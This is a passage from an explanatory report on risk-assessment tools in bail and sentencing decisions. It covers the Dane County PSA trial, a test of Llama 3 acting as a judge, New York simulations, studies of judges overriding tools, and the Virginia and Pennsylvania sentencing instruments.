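- In 89 cases the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set money bail. Nobody knows how these defendants would have behaved on a signature bond.

The researchers calculate the two ends of the range, called bounds, by considering the extreme possibilities for the unknown cases. As an invented example, suppose 65 of the 195 had a new arrest and 130 did not. The table shows how many more errors the PSA would have made than the judge.

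| | If none of the 89 would have a new arrest | If all 89 would |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false positives | 130 − 89 = 41 | 130 |
| Extra false negatives | −65 | 89 − 65 = 24 |
| Extra errors in total | −24 | 154 |

In this example, using the PSA alone would certainly lead to more needless money bail than the judge's decisions, by between 41 and 130 cases. Whether it would lead to more errors in total is uncertain. If a false positive counts *c* times as much as a false negative, the PSA has a higher loss than the judge even in its best case when 41 × *c* is more than 65, or *c* is above about 1.6.

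The width of the range is (1 + *c*) × *u*, where *u* is the share of cases whose outcome remains unknown. The trial's other group helps reduce *u* because the judge, when he saw the PSA, gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom it recommended them, which revealed how more of them behaved. The method is much less informative when judges are harsher than the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues also applied it to sentencing data from Pennsylvania, where judges had incarcerated people in 27% of cases despite a prediction of no rearrest. The range was so wide that they could not tell whether the judges or the tool did better.

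In the real Dane County data, as in the example, the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless money bail than the judge, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The PSA's overall misclassification rate for new arrests could have been higher or lower than the judge's. The judge was clearly better only when *c* was at least 1.78 for new arrests, 1.63 for failure to appear and 0.35 for new violent arrests. Among non-white defendants, the PSA's misclassification rate for new arrests was significantly higher than the judge's even with equal weights, but the comparison was inconclusive for white defendants and for women. The PSA was not clearly better at any value of *c* from 0.01 to 100.

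The paper's abstract states more simply that replacing the judge with an algorithm "yields worse classification performance". The evidence supports this well for needless money bail, but when both kinds of error are counted, whether the claim holds depends on the outcome and on how bad one thinks each error is.

The results measure the performance of the county's recommendations, which depend on where local officials set the cut-offs, so they do not show that the judge predicted behaviour better than the PSA's scores. Those cut-offs would have put 36% of defendants on money bail, compared with the judge's 25%, and a harsher rule tends to produce more false positives even if its forecasts are just as good. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a rule that never sets money bail and so makes no forecast. It beat the judge when *c* was more than about 2, because a lenient rule does well when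 false positives are weighted heavily, even if it uses no information about the defendant. To compare forecasts, researchers would have to move the cut-off until the PSA led to a recommendation of money bail as often as the judge set it, which is closer to what simulations with stronger models do.

The researchers also looked for a rule to decide when to show the judge the PSA. The best one they found would show it only when the scores for failure to appear and new arrest were relatively high and the violence flag was on. It would prevent about one error in every 100 cases.

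### A language model as the judge

The same study tested Llama 3, a large language model that Meta released in April 2024, as the sole decision-maker. The researchers told it to act as a Dane County judge and gave it 12 facts about each defendant, the same information that goes into the PSA. They told it to choose release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high" and money bail if the risks of misconduct were "too high", and then to explain its answer.

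Llama 3 would have ordered substantially more needless money bail than the judge, overall and in every racial and sex group examined. Its overall misclassification rate was also higher. As with the PSA, its false negative rate generally did not differ significantly from the judge's.

This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the researchers tried only one model with one prompt. It is weaker still about current models, which are far more capable than Llama 3. The judge could read the police account and hear both lawyers, while Llama 3 had only the 12 facts. The prompt also did not define "too high" or include how often defendants in the county have new arrests. Llama 3's harshness may therefore reflect a poor guess about how much risk to tolerate as much as a poor forecast, and a newer model given the same prompt could make the same mistake.

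Other recent studies test language models on different judicial tasks. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, another model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. But the result doesn't carry over to bail, because deciding such an appeal takes legal reasoning and doesn't involve predicting anyone's behaviour.

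*Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tests models that can process images as well as text on bail cases, by pairing mugshots with case reports and asking for the court's decision. The correct answer is whatever the court decided, so a model that copied all the court's mistakes would get a perfect score. The Dane County method is a better test because it measures decisions against what defendants went on to do. It would also be easy to repeat with a newer model, because the trial data are public and researchers would need only the model's answer in each of the 1,891 cases.

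## When judges overrule the tool, and whether a fixed rule would do better

The Dane County trial mostly tested one judge, but economists have compared larger groups of judges with algorithms. In one big city, about 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. However, research on New York suggests that letting a formula make every decision could make outcomes worse.

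### What judges know that a tool does not

An override helps if the judge knows something relevant that the tool leaves out, such as why Owen missed his hearing. Judges seem to have extra information fairly often. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of Harris County, Texas, tries to reproduce each judge's decisions with a few simple rules based on recorded data. The rules fail to explain between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the judge. The researchers read the hearing records and forms for a sample of these cases and found a reason for the decision every time. Some records contained errors. In other cases, the data left out charges in other counties or a detail the judge mentioned.

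These reasons explain why a decision was unusual, but they don't show that it was right. Some are arguments for better record-keeping as much as for discretion, since a tool could count charges from other counties if somebody entered them.

Judges also give extra weight to facts that the tool has already counted. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023, and the city's tool recommended release on recognizance in 88% of them. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), judges often rejected that recommendation for people with unstable housing, earlier warrants or past convictions, although the tool had already counted these. A judge who sees Owen's score of 4 and then sets money bail because of his missed hearing has counted the hearing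 twice.

How often judges follow the tool also seems to depend on location. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed it 72% of the time in the Bronx and 58% in Brooklyn, but only 39% to 43% in the other three boroughs.

A judge can override a tool even when she agrees with it about risk. Suppose a judge and a tool rank 10 defendants in the same order, but the tool's designers would release eight of them and the judge releases five. She has overridden three recommendations because she tolerates less risk, and her forecasts are no better or worse than the tool's. To find out whether a judge forecasts better than the tool, researchers have to compare her with a rule that releases the same number of people.

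### The missing outcomes

Comparing a fixed rule with judges' decisions runs into the selective labels problem. The rule would release some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) points out in its analysis of bail that historical data alone can't directly show the effects of a hypothetical rule.

As an invented example, suppose a court assigns 3,000 cases at random to three judges.

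| | Strict judge | Middling judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 600 | 800 | 900 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 60 | 96 | 117 |
| Misconduct rate among those released | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| Jailed, so outcome unknown | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Possible misconduct if the judge had released all 1,000 | 60 to 460 | 96 to 296 | 117 to 217 |

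A researcher who had only the strict judge's cases could conclude that between 60 and 460 of the 1,000 would have committed misconduct if released, but could not be more precise. The judge may have jailed 400 of them for good reasons that are missing from the data, so the researcher can't safely arrive at a total of 100 by assuming that those 400 would have behaved like the 600 who were released.

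Because random assignment makes the three groups alike on average, the lenient judge's cases narrow the range to between 117 and 217 for the strict judge's defendants too. Researchers can also extend the trend to get a single estimate. Here, the misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so releasing everyone should lead to a rate of 14%, or 140 people. This assumes that the trend continues for the last 100 defendants, whom even the lenient judge jailed and who may be the most dangerous.

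Researchers can also test an algorithm on the lenient judge's cases, because they know how all 900 people she released behaved. They remove the 300 with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them, which leaves 600 free, as many as the strict judge released. If 48 of those 600 committed misconduct, the algorithm did better than the strict judge, who had 60. This test doesn't require guessing how people in jail would have behaved. However, the lenient judge had already jailed 100 people, perhaps for reasons the algorithm could not have detected, so the algorithm's result partly reflects her decisions.

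Courts rarely assign judges by lot, but shift schedules can have nearly the same effect. In New York City, a case goes to whichever judge is sitting at the time. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) compares cases from the same courtroom, shift, day of the week and month, and treats the choice of judge within each group as random.

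### New York's simulated gains

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this variation to compare the city's judges with a machine-learning model. Their data covered about 758,000 release decisions following arrests between late 2008 and late 2013. The model estimates how likely each defendant is to miss court, using many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it.

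The researchers then simulated a rule that releases defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first. If it released as many people as the judges had, crime would fall by up to 24.7%. If it instead allowed as much crime as the judges had, jailing would fall by up to 41.9%. A city could not have both gains in full. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, the only risk that, under New York law, judges were supposed to consider.

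In a related sample that Rambachan and Ludwig took from the same records, judges released 72% of defendants, and 15.1% of those released missed court. For every 1,000 defendants, about 109 missed court and 280 were in jail. If the simulated gains applied to this sample, the rule could reduce either the number who missed court to about 82 or the number in jail to about 163.

The PSA's recommendations had no such advantage over the judge in Dane County. But their cut-offs were fixed, whereas the New York simulation used a more flexible model and could match the judges' release rate exactly.

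The simulated rule would release many people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. They based their estimates on released defendants with similar records and checked them by comparing strict and lenient judges. If judges jailed people for sound reasons missing from the data, the estimated gains are too large.

In an earlier version of *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Rambachan argues that pooling judges' decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, works only if all judges have the same aims and equally good private information, and don't vary their aims by type of defendant. If judges are deliberately more lenient with young defendants, for example, a comparison that assumes they care only about risk would count that leniency as bad forecasting.

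### Which judges make mistakes, and about whom

Rambachan tests each judge separately, asking whether any plausible preferences, combined with any private information, could explain that judge's decisions.

Suppose a judge releases many defendants from one group, and 40% of them miss court. She also jails many defendants from a second group of the same race and age. More lenient judges released enough similar defendants to show that at most 25% of those she jailed from the second group would have missed court. However strict she is, she could have jailed fewer people and had fewer missed hearings by jailing some of those she released from the first group and releasing slightly more of those she jailed from the second. Rambachan calls this a systematic prediction mistake.

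Among the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least five (20%) made such mistakes. The true share could be higher, because the test can't detect errors that a judge's preferences or private information might explain. The minimum rises to 32% if preferences can depend on race and on whether the charge is a felony, instead of on race and age. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed hearings, at least 64% of the judges made such mistakes.

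The largest errors all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. The judges who made these errors treated very safe and very risky defendants as more alike than they were. Every judge passed the test when it covered only the middle three-fifths.

This pattern matters for how much to automate. Rambachan simulated two rules for the judges who had made mistakes. The first, which took over only their decisions about the safest and riskiest fifths of defendants, never did worse than the judges, and at best did 20% better on a measure that combines missed hearings with the detention rate. The second, which took over all their decisions, did better than the judges at most of the values that Rambachan and Ludwig tried for the harm of jailing someone needlessly, but no better or worse over a middle range. In the 2022 version of Rambachan's paper, full replacement lowered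 the measure by up to 25% in some cases.

A formula that corrects a judge's errors can still do harm because it also discards what the judge knows. Rambachan, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, describes a trade-off between the mistakes humans make with information the algorithm also has and the useful information only humans have. The mistakes appear to outweigh the benefit of that extra information for defendants at the extremes of the risk scale, but the judge's information may be worth keeping for those in the middle.

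These results depend on an assumption about judges' preferences. If a judge takes pity on defendants with families, for instance, and family circumstances also affect who misses court, a deliberate choice could look like a mistake. Researchers can't use the test to distinguish the two unless they decide beforehand which characteristics may affect a judge's preferences.

### Judges who could see the tool's advice

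The New York studies compare judges with a model the judges never saw, so those studies can't show whether overrides help. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received a recommendation and could reject it. The details here come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main results.

The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of failing to appear and on their risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for those who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of recommendations overall.

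Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a rule that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those the tool scores as lowest risk. A judge who released 85% of defendants, for example, was compared with a rule that released the 85% with the lowest scores. Matching the release rates removes any difference in strictness, so the comparison depends only on who is released. They filled in the missing outcomes by extending the trend across strict and lenient judges, as in the invented example.

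About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by picking the same number of people at random.

The comparison with random choice is the least certain of these results. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. If so, the defendants whom judges jailed would have had a rate of about 9%, well below that of the defendants they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 16.7%, two standard errors higher, the jailed group's rate would be about 21%, and the judges as a whole would have done better than random choice.

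The comparison with the tool is more secure. The share of judges who did worse than the tool stayed close to 90% when the researchers looked at missed hearings and arrests separately, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It was still at least 87% when they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that. These results depend mostly on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse.

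The city's procedure gave judges little chance to learn anything useful. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, without speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. Prosecutors almost never attended. Dane County's judge heard from both sides, which may be one reason he did better relative to the PSA. The 90% figure therefore applies to judges who decide mostly from written reports, and it may be too pessimistic for courts that hold proper hearings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the wider research comparing judges with algorithms as mixed, and say there is little evidence on when overrides help.

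### What the better judges do differently

The better judges rejected the tool's recommendations about as often as the others did, for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree made no clear difference to whether a judge was in the better group. Only a background in police work did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

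Angelova and colleagues classed judges as "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the tool, and as "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group therefore probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the tool.

The two groups differed mainly in how they used information outside the tool's formula. Low-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They gave too little weight to more predictive warnings from pretrial officers, such as evidence that the defendant had threatened a victim. They also set money bail more often, while high-skill judges preferred conditions such as drug treatment or counselling. In a survey about money bail decisions, low-skill judges rated demographic facts such as race as more important, while high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant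 could afford.

Low-skill judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They jailed more low-risk defendants in the unrelated cases that followed. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* shows that their release rate was about 12 percentage points lower by the second work period afterwards, while the high-skill judges' rate stayed close to normal.

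About a third of all judges produced smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk than the tool would have. Judges who were more accurate than the tool were also more likely to be fairer by this measure, so in this city, at least, judges could override the tool without having to choose between accuracy and fairness.

### What happens when judges comply more often

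In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared how often judges followed recommendations to release. About 15% of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the tool often penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. The judge's area, age and former occupation partly predicted compliance, but the data did not explain half of the variation.

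Judges who followed the tool more often released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed it less often, yet the people who came before the two groups had the same rate of recidivism. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among the judges who followed it more often. The researchers conclude that if the other judges did the same, they could release more people without affecting public safety.

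This is encouraging, but the result may reflect leniency more than the tool. The study measures compliance only by recommendations to release, so a judge who ignored the score and released everybody would count as fully compliant. Perhaps the strict judges were jailing many people who posed little danger, and any encouragement to release more of them would have worked equally well. The comparison between judges also can't show how a strict judge would behave under pressure to comply. She might start releasing the defendants she was least worried about, or she might release some she was right to worry about.

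### When judges defer and when they don't

Court data record which recommendations judges reject but seldom their reasons. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023 and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them.

Several judges said they relied on scores most when they were rushed. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, normally tries to work out what produced a high score before accepting it. When he has rushed into court unprepared, he opens the file and goes straight to the score. He is then substituting the score for his own judgment, even under the mildest kind of rule and though he knows that the scores contain errors.

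Judge Williams finds scores most useful when they are very high or very low. Judge Miller advises colleagues to follow the tool for anyone they were going to release on recognizance anyway. In those cases, the judge agrees with the tool without being influenced by it.

Judges also cite scores to deflect blame. Judge Hall admits to citing the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". This is more direct evidence that a recommendation protects judges from blame than Albright could get from Kentucky's bail records. It also complicates Esthappan's own conclusion that judges invoke scores to justify punitive decisions, since a judge who overrides a victim's wish to have someone locked up is being lenient.

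Judges overrule scores when the charge is serious or when the tool leaves out something they think important, such as a weapon, a victim or a juvenile record. Judge Garcia ignored a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score whose gun had an extended magazine. Other judges distrusted scores based partly on unemployment or a lack of schooling, which they saw as signs of poverty rather than danger.

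Judges face more political risk from releasing someone than from jailing them. Judge Jones described the "worst nightmare" as releasing someone on a lower bond who then hurts somebody. If a judge jails a person who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out. This imbalance would explain why judges override release recommendations for serious charges even when the score is low, and it fits how the mid-Atlantic judges reacted to other defendants' crimes.

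Interviews are limited evidence of how judges behave. The 27 judges interviewed were fewer than half of those hearing these cases, and people are not always good at explaining their own decisions. Still, the judges volunteered some unflattering habits, and those admissions are easier to believe.

### Giving the tool only some of the decisions

Courts could make a fixed rule binding only where judges' predictions are worst, and leave the tool advisory in other cases. Rambachan's results point to the safest and riskiest defendants, and Kentucky's administrative release already works this way for some low-risk people. Judges might accept a partial rule more readily than full automation, since some, like Judge Williams, already trust the extreme scores.

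But Judge Garcia's two overrides were also at the extremes of the scale. A binding rule would have released the man with the gun and detained the 62-year-old. Legislators could exclude gun charges, much as Kentucky excludes violent ones, but they can't list every exception in advance. The 62-year-old's case is more troubling because the rule would have put someone in jail. Binding rules are therefore much easier to justify at the bottom of the scale, where they only release people, than at the top.

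Another option is to let only judges with good records override the tool. Skill seems to persist. In the mid-Atlantic city, a judge whose early cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the tool's had a rate about 0.7 points above it in later cases. However, Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well any individual judge performs. Those judges had about 600 cases each on average, and judges in many courts have fewer. The scheme would also be unfair to defendants, since someone with an excellent reason for an exception could not get one if their judge wasn't allowed to override the tool.

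A quota would set how many defendants a judge must release but let the judge choose which ones. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) analyses a policy for New York under which the strictest 90% of judges must match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. This targets strictness, which varies a lot between judges, and lets them keep using information that only they have. It would not help a judge who ranks defendants badly to rank them better, and that judge would have to release more people based on the bad ranking. The quota could also be unfair in a week when one judge's cases were unusually dangerous.

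Giving judges feedback on how their decisions turned out would take no power away from them. In Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, laypeople predicted reoffending from descriptions of defendants, and they fell further behind algorithms when they got no immediate feedback on each prediction. Judges normally work without such feedback. A defendant may miss a hearing months after the bail decision, and that hearing may be before a different judge.

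Telling judges about each released defendant who was arrested again could make their decisions worse, because they would hear only about errors of leniency, and low-skill judges already overreact to those. A fairer report would also tell a judge how people like the ones she jailed behaved when her colleagues released them. A hypothetical report might read, "Of 50 people with this score whom you would usually detain, 44 came back to court." Courts that assign cases at random could produce real figures of this kind. Nobody has shown that judges would change their decisions in response, and the laypeople in the experiment, unlike judges, had no reputation to protect and no caseload.

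### What the simulations leave out

The simulated gains in New York assume that judges always follow the rule. Rambachan and Ludwig call 100% compliance a "thought exercise" and stress that such tools are meant to assist judges. An advisory version would achieve much less if judges rejected its recommendations as often as those in Kentucky did. The 24.7% figure is therefore a reason to consider binding rules, but a poor forecast of what a court would gain from an advisory tool.

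Even a binding rule might not get full compliance. Esthappan cites earlier research in which court staff adjusted the information they entered until the score matched their own opinion. Prosecutors choose the charges, which can decide whether a rule applies. A rule that took discretion away from judges could shift some of it to court staff and prosecutors, who make these choices out of public view.

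Simulations also assume that future defendants will resemble past ones. The New York data end in 2013, and in 2019 the state changed the rules on when judges can set bail. The mid-Atlantic data end in March 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews and the city temporarily stopped using its tool. A model trained on earlier cases might still rank people well after such changes, but its predicted rates could be badly wrong, and a fixed cut-off would then jail too many or too few people.

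A court would normally find such errors by checking what happened to the people it released. A binding rule would stop even lenient judges from releasing anyone above the cut-off, so the court could not discover that some high-scoring defendants had become safe to release. It could still find these errors by releasing a few such defendants at random, but it would have to defend that policy when one of them hurt somebody.

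## Risk scores in sentencing

A sentence depends on what the offender deserves and on deterrence, as well as on risk, so a better forecast of risk does not automatically produce a better sentence. This makes it harder to justify letting a tool decide the sentence, or to test whether the tool would do better than the judge.

### Why a forecast can't settle a sentence

Suppose a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old commit a burglary together, and a tool correctly estimates their chances of committing another felony at 50% and 20%. A judge who wants only to prevent crime by locking people up should give the younger man the longer sentence, while one who thinks young people are less to blame for what they do should give him the shorter one. A more accurate tool would help the first judge but give the second no reason to change anything. Deterrence depends on how other would-be burglars react, which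 the two men's scores don't measure.

Risk assessment tools estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, but even a judge who cares only about reoffending needs to know how much each possible sentence would change that likelihood. For example, one offender might have a 60% chance of reoffending after either prison or drug treatment, while another might have a 30% chance after prison and a 10% chance after treatment. The first would get the higher risk score, but the choice of sentence would affect only the second offender's chance of reoffending.

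Researchers can't count a judge's errors at sentencing as they can at bail, because no later event shows what the correct sentence was. They can measure whether a tool changed sentences and whether reoffending then fell. The best evidence on both questions comes from Virginia.

### Virginia's tool for diverting offenders

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free some of the prison space this would need, the legislature told a new sentencing commission to build a tool to identify the lowest-risk 25% of eligible drug and property offenders, so that judges could divert them to other punishments. After a pilot, the tool went into use statewide in July 2002.

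Stevenson and Doleac describe how the tool works. The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years. The tool applies to people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. Age counts heavily. Owen, the invented 26-year-old, would get 13 points for being under 30, while five or more past terms in jail or prison add only nine. The original version also counted employment and marital status, but the commission later dropped both.

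If the total is below the cut-off, the judge's form has a tick next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". For someone facing more than a year in prison, the alternative can be probation or a shorter term in a local jail. For someone facing jail, it means no time in custody. The judge can ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, so it is weaker than Kentucky's default at bail.

Almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the lawyers can see the risk score while they negotiate. The effects below therefore reflect how both prosecutors and judges respond to it.

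### What changed after 2002

Stevenson and Doleac first compared people just above and just below the cut-off, who were nearly identical except for the tool's recommendation. In the tool's first two years, those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendation clearly influenced sentences, although judges followed it in only 44% of the cases where it appeared.

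That comparison doesn't show whether the tool reduced incarceration overall. To measure that, the researchers compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones before and after July 2002. The table gives results from Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023).

| Outcome for eligible offenders | Before the tool | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | 79% | Up 1.0 point | 0.9 points |
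| Sentence length | – | Up about 4% | About 2% |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19% | Up 0.8 points | 0.5 points |

None of these changes is statistically significant at the 5% level, but all are in the wrong direction for a tool meant to save prison space without increasing crime. The 2019 version of the study reported a significant rise of about one point in new convictions. The test in the table allows for similarities among cases in the same judicial circuit, which makes the estimate less certain.

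Incarceration did not fall, apparently because judges responded both when the form recommended an alternative to incarceration and when it did not. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and about 10% longer for the highest fifth. The commission had designed the tool only to reduce punishment, but judges may take the lack of a recommendation as a warning.

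From July 2001, a high score on Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and no score lowered it. People just above the first cut-off got sentences about 34% longer than those just below. But among people convicted of rape, the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points overall and sentences became about 24% shorter, because greater leniency toward people with low scores outweighed the harsher treatment of those with high scores.

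Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover, as several judges told them. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. This resembles Albright's explanation for Kentucky. The rival explanation is that judges learned from the scores that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. It is less convincing because the tool ranks offenders without giving probabilities.

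### Why reoffending did not fall

If judges moved jail and prison time from low-risk people to high-risk people, reoffending should have dropped at least a little, but it didn't. People just above the cut-off, who served more time than those just below it, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing and 6 points less likely within seven. This comparison doesn't support one possible explanation, that incarceration makes people more likely to commit crimes after release.

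The scores may also predict reconviction too weakly to help much. The tenth of offenders with the highest scores had a reconviction rate about 14 percentage points above that of the tenth with the lowest, among those who stayed out of custody. Suppose the tool leads judges to jail six high-risk people in every 100 offenders instead of six low-risk ones. Even if jail prevented all their reoffending for three years, the swap would prevent fewer than one new conviction per 100 offenders, and the estimates show no sign of that gain.

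Stevenson and Doleac put the most weight on a third explanation, that judges had aims other than preventing crime. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative punishment. That difference is large for defendants above the cut-off, only 16% of whom got one overall.

A young defendant usually has a shorter record than an older one with the same score, because age adds 13 points to the young defendant's score. Judges may have been responding to the shorter record, but probably not only to that, since the guideline sentence already takes criminal history into account. Criminal law has also long treated the young leniently, on the grounds that they are more impulsive and less to blame. Judges probably knew that young people reoffend more.

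This fits Rambachan's warning that people comparing judges with algorithms can mistake deliberate leniency for bad forecasting. The argument is weaker for bail, where judges aren't supposed to consider blame, though they may still be reluctant to jail a teenager.

### Race and the judges who used the tool most

Judges also departed from the tool in ways that are harder to defend. In Stevenson and Doleac's later analysis, Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence. The comparison also controls for the judge and for a second risk estimate based on more information, so differences in predicted risk that the score missed probably don't explain the gap. By the same measure, defendants under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants.

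The scores themselves differed by race. Among people for whom the guidelines recommended prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence to fall below the cut-off. Prior incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to this gap. However, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities after the commission removed employment and marital status from the formula.

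They also found no evidence that introducing the tool had widened racial disparities in sentencing across the state, although they could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in the relative length of Black defendants' sentences. But among the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cut-off, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. These judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so this doesn't show that making every judge follow the tool would have the same effect.

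### If judges had always followed the recommendation

Strict compliance would have reduced incarceration, but the size of the reduction depends on what "alternative punishment" means. Stevenson and Doleac simulated several rules. The two rules below change sentences only for people under the cut-off, but the effects are averages for all eligible offenders. In this sample, 76% of eligible offenders were incarcerated before the tool was introduced.

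| What everyone below the cut-off would get | Share incarcerated | Typical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison | Down 19 points | About 40% shorter |
| 12 months in jail if the guidelines recommend prison, and no custody if they recommend jail | Down 7 points | About 12% shorter |

Either rule would have saved more prison space than the tool did as advice. The simulations don't show how much crime the people whom judges locked up would have committed if a rule had released them, because the researchers chose not to guess.

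Young defendants would have borne much of the harm if judges had fully complied with the tool. In the 2019 version of the paper, the tool as judges actually used it raised the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their relative sentence length by about 12%. Under full compliance, the increases would have been 15 points and roughly 50% (the paper gives both 45% and 53%), so judges prevented most of the effect by ignoring the tool.

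The racial effects were less certain. A rule against custody for low-risk people would have raised Black defendants' chance of incarceration by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants'. The increase was smaller and not statistically significant under a rule that gave low-risk people facing prison short jail terms instead. The more differently a rule treats people above and below the cut-off, the more any racial gap in the scores will affect sentences.

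### What Virginia's judges said

The tool's influence faded, as happened in Kentucky. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have paid attention to the tool while it was new, or they may have tried it and found it unhelpful.

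Brandon Garrett and John Monahan's *Judging Risk* combines judges' own accounts with sentencing data. In the year to mid-2016, 8,443 offenders were eligible, and 3,396 of them scored below the cut-off for low risk. Of these low-risk offenders, 42% received an alternative sentence, which could still include time in a local jail, compared with 23% of those above the cut-off. Only about 17% of all eligible offenders were both rated low risk and given an alternative sentence. Individual judges gave alternative sentences to between 7% and 85% of the low-risk offenders they sentenced.

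The researchers then surveyed the state's 161 circuit judges, and 85 replied. Eight in ten agreed that the risk of another crime should influence sentences for drug and property offences. But only about half always or almost always considered the tool's result. One judge wrote, "I also don't go to psychics." About a third relied mainly on their own experience.

Many judges had the more practical objection that they lacked good alternatives to jail. Seven in ten rated the available alternatives, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more of them would change their sentencing. One described a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview. Judges also used more alternatives to jail in places with more treatment, though this may be because richer or more liberal districts have both.

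A judge in this position can accept the forecast completely and still reject the recommendation. A binding rule would not help much unless the state also paid for the treatment or was willing to release people without it. Six in ten judges thought having to write down a reason for rejecting a low-risk recommendation would increase the use of alternatives, but two-thirds opposed such a requirement, several because of the extra paperwork.

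### Pennsylvania's unused tool

Judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored the state's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, introduced in July 2020 after a decade of preparation, and some did not know it existed. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports on interviews with 23 officials, 15 of them judges. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing a decision.

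The tool adds up points for age, sex, the current offence and past convictions to predict reconviction within three years. The judge never sees the score. If it is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", a recommendation to order a background report on the offender. Otherwise, the form shows "NA". The designers hoped the reports would help judges identify people who could be given an alternative to prison.

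This odd design was a compromise. Between 2017 and 2019, the state's sentencing commission received more than 100 public statements on the tool, nearly all hostile, and many critics feared it would worsen racial bias. The commission was legally required to produce a tool, so it removed the most controversial parts, including the display of scores. The revised tool was less likely to bias a judge but much less informative, since it displayed the same words for the safest and the riskiest offenders.

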